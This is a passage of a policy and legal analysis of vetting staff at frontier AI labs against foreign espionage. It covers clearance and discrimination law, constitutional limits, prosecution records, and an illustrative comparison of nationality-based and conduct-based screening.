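Discrimination law is a bigger problem. Suppose an agency advises a lab not to give a Chinese-born U.S. citizen access to its weights, and keeps its reasons secret. If the lab follows the advice and she sues, *Egan* does not protect the lab, because no agency has decided whether she may see classified information. The lab would have to persuade a jury that it acted for a lawful reason, but it may not know the agency's reasons, and the government may refuse to disclose them. The lab would be safer if it responded to the advice by investigating for itself and acted only on what it found.

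### The NSA's proposal for cryptography researchers

By early December the NSA had sent AI companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for staff doing sensitive cryptography work, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency also wanted the first look at any significant code-breaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at its request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

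The NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026). Its published remarks did not address the clearance proposal.

The proposal does not fit easily into the clearance system. A weakness that a lab's own model finds in a public encryption method is not classified unless the government owns or controls the work, so nobody needs a clearance to see it. The NSA could solve this by bringing the research under a classified contract. The Commerce Department could instead try to restrict the research through export controls, but those would not exclude green card holders, whereas a clearance requirement would.

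A lab that adopted the clearance requirement merely because the NSA had asked would take a considerable legal risk. It would be refusing to hire green card holders and refugees as cryptographers, and a request is not one of the government requirements that excuse citizenship discrimination. But the companies may not object to the requirement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work happens and who sees it. The researchers who would lose their work have a stronger reason to go to court than the companies do.

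### Bills in Congress

The defense authorization act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for companies that develop or host AI for it. The standards must cover insider threats, among other risks. Congress has not ordered frontier labs to vet their staff, but because of these standards, some labs could have to do so under their Pentagon contracts.

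The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill from June 2025, would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI that covers personnel vetting. The playbook would help a startup with no security department, but it would only be advice, so a lab that followed it would still have to comply with every state and federal limit on screening.

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. If Congress set up a regulator for the labs, it could also authorize that regulator to write vetting rules, as it did with the NRC.

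Lyons proposes giving companies authority to check employees for foreign influence. Unlike a mandate, a statute that only allowed these checks would not trigger California's exemptions, so it would have to override the state rules expressly. A bill modeled on the nuclear rule would also need to define the jobs it covers, give labs access to FBI records and provide an appeal.

### When the Constitution applies to a private employer

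Government involvement can also make the Fourth Amendment apply to private companies, which it ordinarily does not bind. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), unions challenged federal regulations on drug and alcohol tests for railroad crews. The regulations required blood and urine tests after major accidents and allowed railroads to test workers who had broken certain safety rules. The government argued that the optional tests were private searches.

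The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the Fourth Amendment applied, because the regulations had overridden state laws and union contracts that stood in the way of the optional tests, had given the government a right to the results, and did not let workers refuse. A law that let labs search employees' phones, overrode California laws that stood in the way, and sent the results to the NSA would look much the same, even if it did not require any lab to search.

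The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court upheld the railroad tests in *Skinner* because an impaired crew can kill many people before anyone notices a problem. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit also allowed random drug tests of clerical and maintenance workers who could enter the protected area at Diablo Canyon. But on the day it decided *Skinner*, the Supreme Court declined to approve drug tests for all Customs Service staff who handled classified material, because the category seemed to include baggage clerks and animal caretakers. A federal order to drug-test the 40 people who can copy a lab's weights would therefore have a good chance in court, but not if it also covered the lab's cooks.

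The Fourth Amendment covers searches of people's bodies, bags, phones and homes, but not a call to a former manager. If a search is unlawful, a judge may stop the program or keep the evidence out of a criminal trial. A lab that has found a spy may therefore want proof that it searched on its own initiative, not for the government.

### Government influence over who works at a lab

William Greene was the general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy revoked his security clearance, partly because he had met Soviet embassy officials. He said he had met them to sell his company's products. The company could not use him without a clearance, so he lost his job and later earned about a quarter of his old salary. He never learned who had informed on him. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorized the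 Pentagon to take away his livelihood without letting him confront his accusers. President Eisenhower then created the hearings that contractors' employees have today.

Informal advice to a lab could do the same damage without any hearing. A lab is formally free to ignore the advice, but it may depend on the government for contracts and export licenses. Memorandum 11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. It also creates a reserve of outside AI experts to help the government. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) questions whether taking part in the reserve will become an unspoken condition of doing business with the Pentagon. Accepting government help with vetting could become a similar condition.

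The Constitution limits how the government may use this influence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. If an agency threatened a lab's contracts unless it dismissed researchers who had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, the researchers would have a strong claim against the officials. If an official instead quietly remarked to the lab that one of them seemed unreliable, that researcher would find it much harder to bring a challenge, because she would first have to learn of the remark.

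## The dispute over scrutinizing foreign-national researchers

In April 2026, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, asked nine AI companies how they protect themselves against Chinese espionage. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, they asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them had privileged access to model weights "or weight-adjacent assets", and how that number had changed. In their letter, the senators also asked whether each company believed it could protect its weights from Chinese theft (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). None of the companies appears to have published a reply.

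The senators did not say what they would do with a count of Chinese nationals. It is useful for security only if nationality is a good guide to risk, and the full case for closer scrutiny of foreign researchers needs several premises:

1. Foreign states recruit insiders at AI labs.
2. Some states can coerce their citizens abroad, through law or through relatives at home.
3. Nationality therefore predicts risk well enough to use.
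4. The security gained is worth the cost.
5. No fairer method works as well.

The evidence for recruitment and coercion is good. The evidence that nationality is a useful way to pick out dangerous people is much weaker.

### Recruitment by foreign states

Foreign governments recruit insiders at American technology companies. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials got two Twitter employees to look up private information about the kingdom's critics. One, Ali Alzabarah, fled to Saudi Arabia. In 2022 a jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, then began asking him for technical data. After the FBI confronted the engineer, he helped it lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu. A US court later sentenced Xu to 20 years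 in prison.

The public evidence about AI is more limited. The best-known case is that of former Google engineer Linwei Ding. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's city government.

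In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, the Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In April, Lyons, the former CIA officer, cited all 14 convictions before the Senate Judiciary Committee as evidence of a Chinese system for acquiring technology.

On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out half of those convictions, the seven for economic espionage, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding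 acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Ding's lawyer had told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities linked to a Chinese startup investor. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

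The Ding case therefore shows that an engineer may steal AI secrets to get rich in China, but not that the Chinese government recruited him. Lyons reasonably answers that China has made theft a rational choice by offering money and prestige to people who bring technology home, so nobody needs to give them orders. He says some of the talent programs pay signing bonuses of $500,000 or more. But if money drives the theft, a lab should look for second jobs and secret startups, which people of any nationality can have.

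Other AI cases have little to do with foreign governments. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying its secrets as he prepared to join OpenAI. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, took files from Google's self-driving car project shortly before he left to start a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence. President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

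No American court appears to have convicted anyone of spying on a frontier lab for a foreign government. The lack of convictions is weak reassurance, because a competent spy might not get caught and companies have reasons to keep quiet. Lyons says that public companies often hide thefts to protect their share price, and that the Justice Department brings only 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year out of thousands of incidents. He does not explain where the estimate of thousands comes from.

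### Coercion through law and family

China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens to support intelligence work, contains no exception for those who live abroad. Lyons told the senators that Chinese citizens face imprisonment if they refuse. The law itself provides for only up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, unless the conduct is also a crime. But Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a Chinese engineer in San Francisco could not safely rely on that limit.

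Chinese authorities can also apply pressure without relying on this law. They can question a researcher's parents, or let her visit them and then stop her from leaving. In 2018 they put pressure on a fugitive banker by barring his son and daughter, Victor and Cynthia Liu, both US citizens, from leaving China. The two were stuck there for three years.

The Liu case weakens the argument for using nationality to measure a person's exposure to coercion. Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services, but people who settle abroad and become citizens of another country lose their Chinese citizenship under that same law. Pressure through relatives doesn't depend on citizenship. A lab that restricted only Chinese citizens would clear a naturalized American whose parents live in Wuhan and restrict a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Vancouver.

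Lyons told the committee that Chinese nationals "are often the first victims of this system" and that researchers often do not know who is behind the organization recruiting them. He wants researchers who come under pressure to be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution, with immigration benefits for some informants.

A blanket restriction on Chinese staff would undermine that idea. Suppose security officials in Chengdu visit an engineer's brother and ask about her work. She may report it that afternoon if she expects her lab to help her, but if she expects to lose her access, she has a strong reason to say nothing, and the lab would miss an important warning. The GE engineer was useful to the FBI because a Chinese intelligence officer thought he was worth recruiting.

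### What prosecutions reveal about nationality

Some statistics support treating foreign birth as a risk factor. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration, counted 1,485 people involved in espionage and related crimes against the United States from 1990 to 2019. About 60 percent were foreign-born, when immigrants made up roughly an eighth of the population. Their rate per person was therefore about ten times that of native-born Americans.

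This gap is probably partly real, because a foreign intelligence service finds it easier to approach people who speak its language and come home for holidays. But the figures include only people investigators caught, and investigators find more offenders in the groups they watch most closely.

In a study of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions, the lawyer Andrew Kim found that people of Chinese heritage made up 17 percent of defendants in his sample up to 2008 and 52 percent from 2009 to 2015. More theft for Chinese companies could explain the increase. But Kim also found that prosecutors failed to prove espionage or another serious crime against about one in five Asian defendants, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. That gap suggests that prosecutors did not apply the same standard to all suspects.

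The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was the largest attempt to organize enforcement around one country. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, although many of the others were in China, where American prosecutors could not reach them.

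The Initiative had the least success prosecuting university researchers, whom it mostly accused of hiding Chinese ties on grant forms rather than theft. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a researcher at the University of Tennessee, after a mistrial in which an FBI agent admitted passing on false information about him. In 2024 an appeals court reversed the last remaining conviction against Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas.

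When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute. He accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring the program back under another name, but the Senate did not pass it.

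Asian American civil rights groups, including Asian Americans Advancing Justice and the Asian American Scholar Forum, campaigned against the Justice Department's China Initiative and its revival. They do not deny that China steals technology, but they want investigators to start from evidence of wrongdoing. They warn that private companies that start from nationality will repeat the department's mistakes with fewer safeguards. They seem right to me about process, because Gang Chen and Anming Hu, whom the department prosecuted, at least had lawyers, a public record and a judge, while a researcher whom a lab quietly moves to another team may never learn why.

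Several thieves would also have passed a nationality check. The Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for transferring more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, including technology for detecting missile launches. Because he was a US citizen, a rule restricting those files to citizens would not have excluded him.

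Two of the cases Lyons uses to illustrate the Chinese threat involved insiders who were not Chinese. Dejan Karabasevic, the employee who gave American Superconductor's wind turbine software to the Chinese company Sinovel, was a Serbian who worked in Austria. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist whose $50,000 monthly salary from a Chinese university Lyons mentions, was born in Philadelphia.

### A nationality screen in numbers

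Nationality could be linked to risk and still be a poor screen, because almost everyone in every group is innocent. Mass polygraph testing is a poor screen for the same reason.

Suppose 2,000 people at a lab have access to its most sensitive work. Half are foreign nationals, including 400 Chinese nationals. Five of the 2,000 will try to steal something, which is a deliberately high number. Three of the five are Chinese nationals, one is from another foreign country and one is American. A Chinese national with access is therefore six times as likely to try to steal something as anyone else with access.

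The lab could flag people by nationality or by what they do with their access. A conduct screen would look for things like large transfers to private accounts, files opened without a work reason, and undisclosed outside jobs. Suppose a good conduct screen catches 60 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people, while a poor one catches 40 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent.

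| Screen | Thieves flagged | Thieves missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nationals | 3 | 2 | 397 | 1 in 133 |
| All foreign nationals | 4 | 1 | 996 | 1 in 250 |
| Conduct, good version | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 in 8 |
| Conduct, poor version | 2 | 3 | 100 | 1 in 51 |

The better of the two conduct screens catches as many thieves as the Chinese nationality screen and flags about a twentieth as many innocent people. The worse one misses one more thief, but investigators who follow up its alerts still waste far less time than they would with the nationality screen. A conduct screen would have to flag one in five innocent people to be as indiscriminate as the nationality screen.

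These numbers are invented, and real conduct screens may perform worse. But the result for screening by nationality hardly depends on the exact numbers. For at least half of the flagged Chinese nationals to be thieves, the lab would need at least 200 thieves among them.

Nationality still helps predict theft after the conduct screen has run, so a supporter of nationality screening could argue for using both. If the good version of the conduct screen works equally well on everyone, about one in three of the Chinese nationals it flags is a thief, compared with one in 14 of the others. But it flags only 23 people, and a lab with a security department can investigate all of them without ranking them by nationality.

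The better reply is that a conduct screen catches people only after they have started to do something, and an engineer may need only minutes to copy a set of model weights. Denying her access to the weights avoids that problem. Requiring a second person to approve every copy also avoids it, and stops theft by Americans and by contractors nobody suspected. Two people could conspire, but a foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit both.

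Google had several chances to catch Ding through his conduct, without knowing where he was born. According to his indictment, he pasted Google's files into a notes application and converted them to PDFs before uploading them, and he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China. He also had an undisclosed job as chief executive of a competitor.

Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security proposal for graded vetting calls for "an individual's contacts and conduct to drive the outcome". Reviewing contacts, unlike reviewing conduct, can come close to screening by nationality. If 300 of the 400 Chinese nationals regularly visit or call family in China, a review of foreign contacts will flag all 300. The proposal limits this damage by reserving the deeper review for people who handle sensitive models.

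### The cost in researchers

On the invented figures, barring Chinese nationals removes 132 innocent people for every thief it stops. Someone who thinks a stolen frontier model could decide a war might accept that tradeoff. The tradeoff looks worse if the lab already has a good conduct screen, which on average catches about two of the three Chinese thieves. Barring the rest of the group then stops about one more theft, and the lab loses nearly 400 researchers.

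American labs would struggle to replace foreign-national researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. According to figures it cites from MacroPolo, a think tank project that tracks AI talent, 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

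Neither figure measures how many lab employees are foreign nationals. Many of these researchers have since become US citizens, and the labs do not publish their own numbers. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That is probably a few percent of its staff, though other foreign nationals there will have green cards or different visas.

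Restrictions may also drive away people they do not cover. The main evidence is a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, most of them with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum collected the answers between December 2021 and March 2022, and the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues published the survey in the journal *PNAS* in 2023.

| Response | Share |
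|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Have thought about leaving the country | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants, among those who have had them | 45% |
| Are fearful of conducting research | 42% |
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |

An advocacy group ran the survey while the China Initiative was still under way, and worried scientists had more reason to respond. University researchers also had more to fear from the Initiative than company engineers did, because so many of its cases depended on grant forms. The survey is good evidence that the policy frightened people who had done nothing wrong, but weaker evidence of how many of them would leave.

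The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025, after the Initiative, the pandemic and several rounds of visa restrictions. This is evidence against critics who predict that scrutiny will cause an exodus, although neither the Initiative nor the visa restrictions barred researchers from the work they had come to do.

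Foreign-national researchers barred from frontier models would have somewhere else to go, because China runs programs to recruit them. The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, over alleged communist ties, and in 1955 it deported him. He went on to lead China's missile program.

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, argued for the opposite approach in April 2026, calling foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asking for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them, Dwoskin and colleagues reported. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since it would spend less on visas and lose fewer employees to visa problems. The idea also has some security value, because a researcher whose right to stay depends on one employer is easier to pressure than a citizen.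 But faster citizenship would not protect a researcher's parents in Wuhan, so it is not a substitute for monitoring what people do with their access.

### The claim that fear of discrimination silences warnings

Some people think the labs have the opposite problem, that staff are too afraid of seeming racist to talk about Chinese espionage. The main example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born researcher who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign actors, and had shared it with some board members after a security incident. He said human resources then gave him a warning and told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

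OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. It does not appear to have addressed the alleged remark about racism.

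Only Aschenbrenner's account supports that part of the story, and he had reason to be angry with the company. But it is plausible, because a human resources department that fears discrimination claims might well treat any mention of China as dangerous.

If it happened as he describes, the department misunderstood the law. Discrimination law restricts how an employer treats people, and writing a memo about the Ministry of State Security is not treating anyone differently. An employee may say that Chinese intelligence wants the company's weights and that the weights are badly protected, but he gets into trouble if he says that the Chinese engineers on his team can't be trusted. A lab can make it easier for staff to raise security concerns by telling them which behavior to report, such as a colleague asking for files he does not need, and by promising not to punish good-faith reports.

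Two weeks after the interview, the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and job candidates, and that the venture capital firm Sequoia was urging some of its companies to do the same. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* notes that the report also raised concerns about growing xenophobia at technology companies. Worries about neglected security and about xenophobia can both be justified at the same company if managers suppress general warnings about spying while quietly distrusting particular colleagues.

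### After the October arrest

Supporters of scrutiny can cite the arrest of the OpenAI engineer as a new example, but he is a Saudi with a green card and would not have appeared in the count that Grassley and Banks requested from OpenAI in April. A lab could also flag Saudis, then Emiratis, Russians and Iranians, but each addition would bring it closer to flagging all foreign nationals, who make up half the staff according to the figures above.

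Officials treated the case as a matter of national security from the start. In the Department of Justice announcement, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it showed why the new Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, was so important. Neither he nor the FBI director called for restrictions on foreign staff. Some people in the industry argued that its reliance on foreign workers was a security risk. Defenders of this reliance could point out that five of the six technology leaders who had received national medals from President Trump a week earlier were immigrants.

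Before the president's June executive order, administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. The June letter to Anthropic briefly had much the same effect there.

Labs also worry that the government could use their foreign staff against them. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reports. Companies list many remote risks in such filings, and there is no public sign that the government has taken such action. But Anthropic had some grounds for concern, because the administration had tightened checks on H-1B applicants, suspended several technology companies from the PERM green card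 process, and proposed ending the 60 days that foreign workers have to find a new job after losing one.

Anthropic had also already fought the Pentagon, which labeled it a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. In August, a judge held that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the judge found no evidence that the company had since become a saboteur. A month later, however, Anthropic lost a legal fight to shed the label, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

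A researcher on an H-1B visa at such a company may face pressure from a foreign intelligence service that knows where her family lives, an employer that may see her as a risk, and a US government that may be angry with her employer. If the proposal to end the 60-day grace period takes effect, she would lose her right to stay almost as soon as she lost her job. Telling the lab's security team that someone had approached her would then be even riskier.
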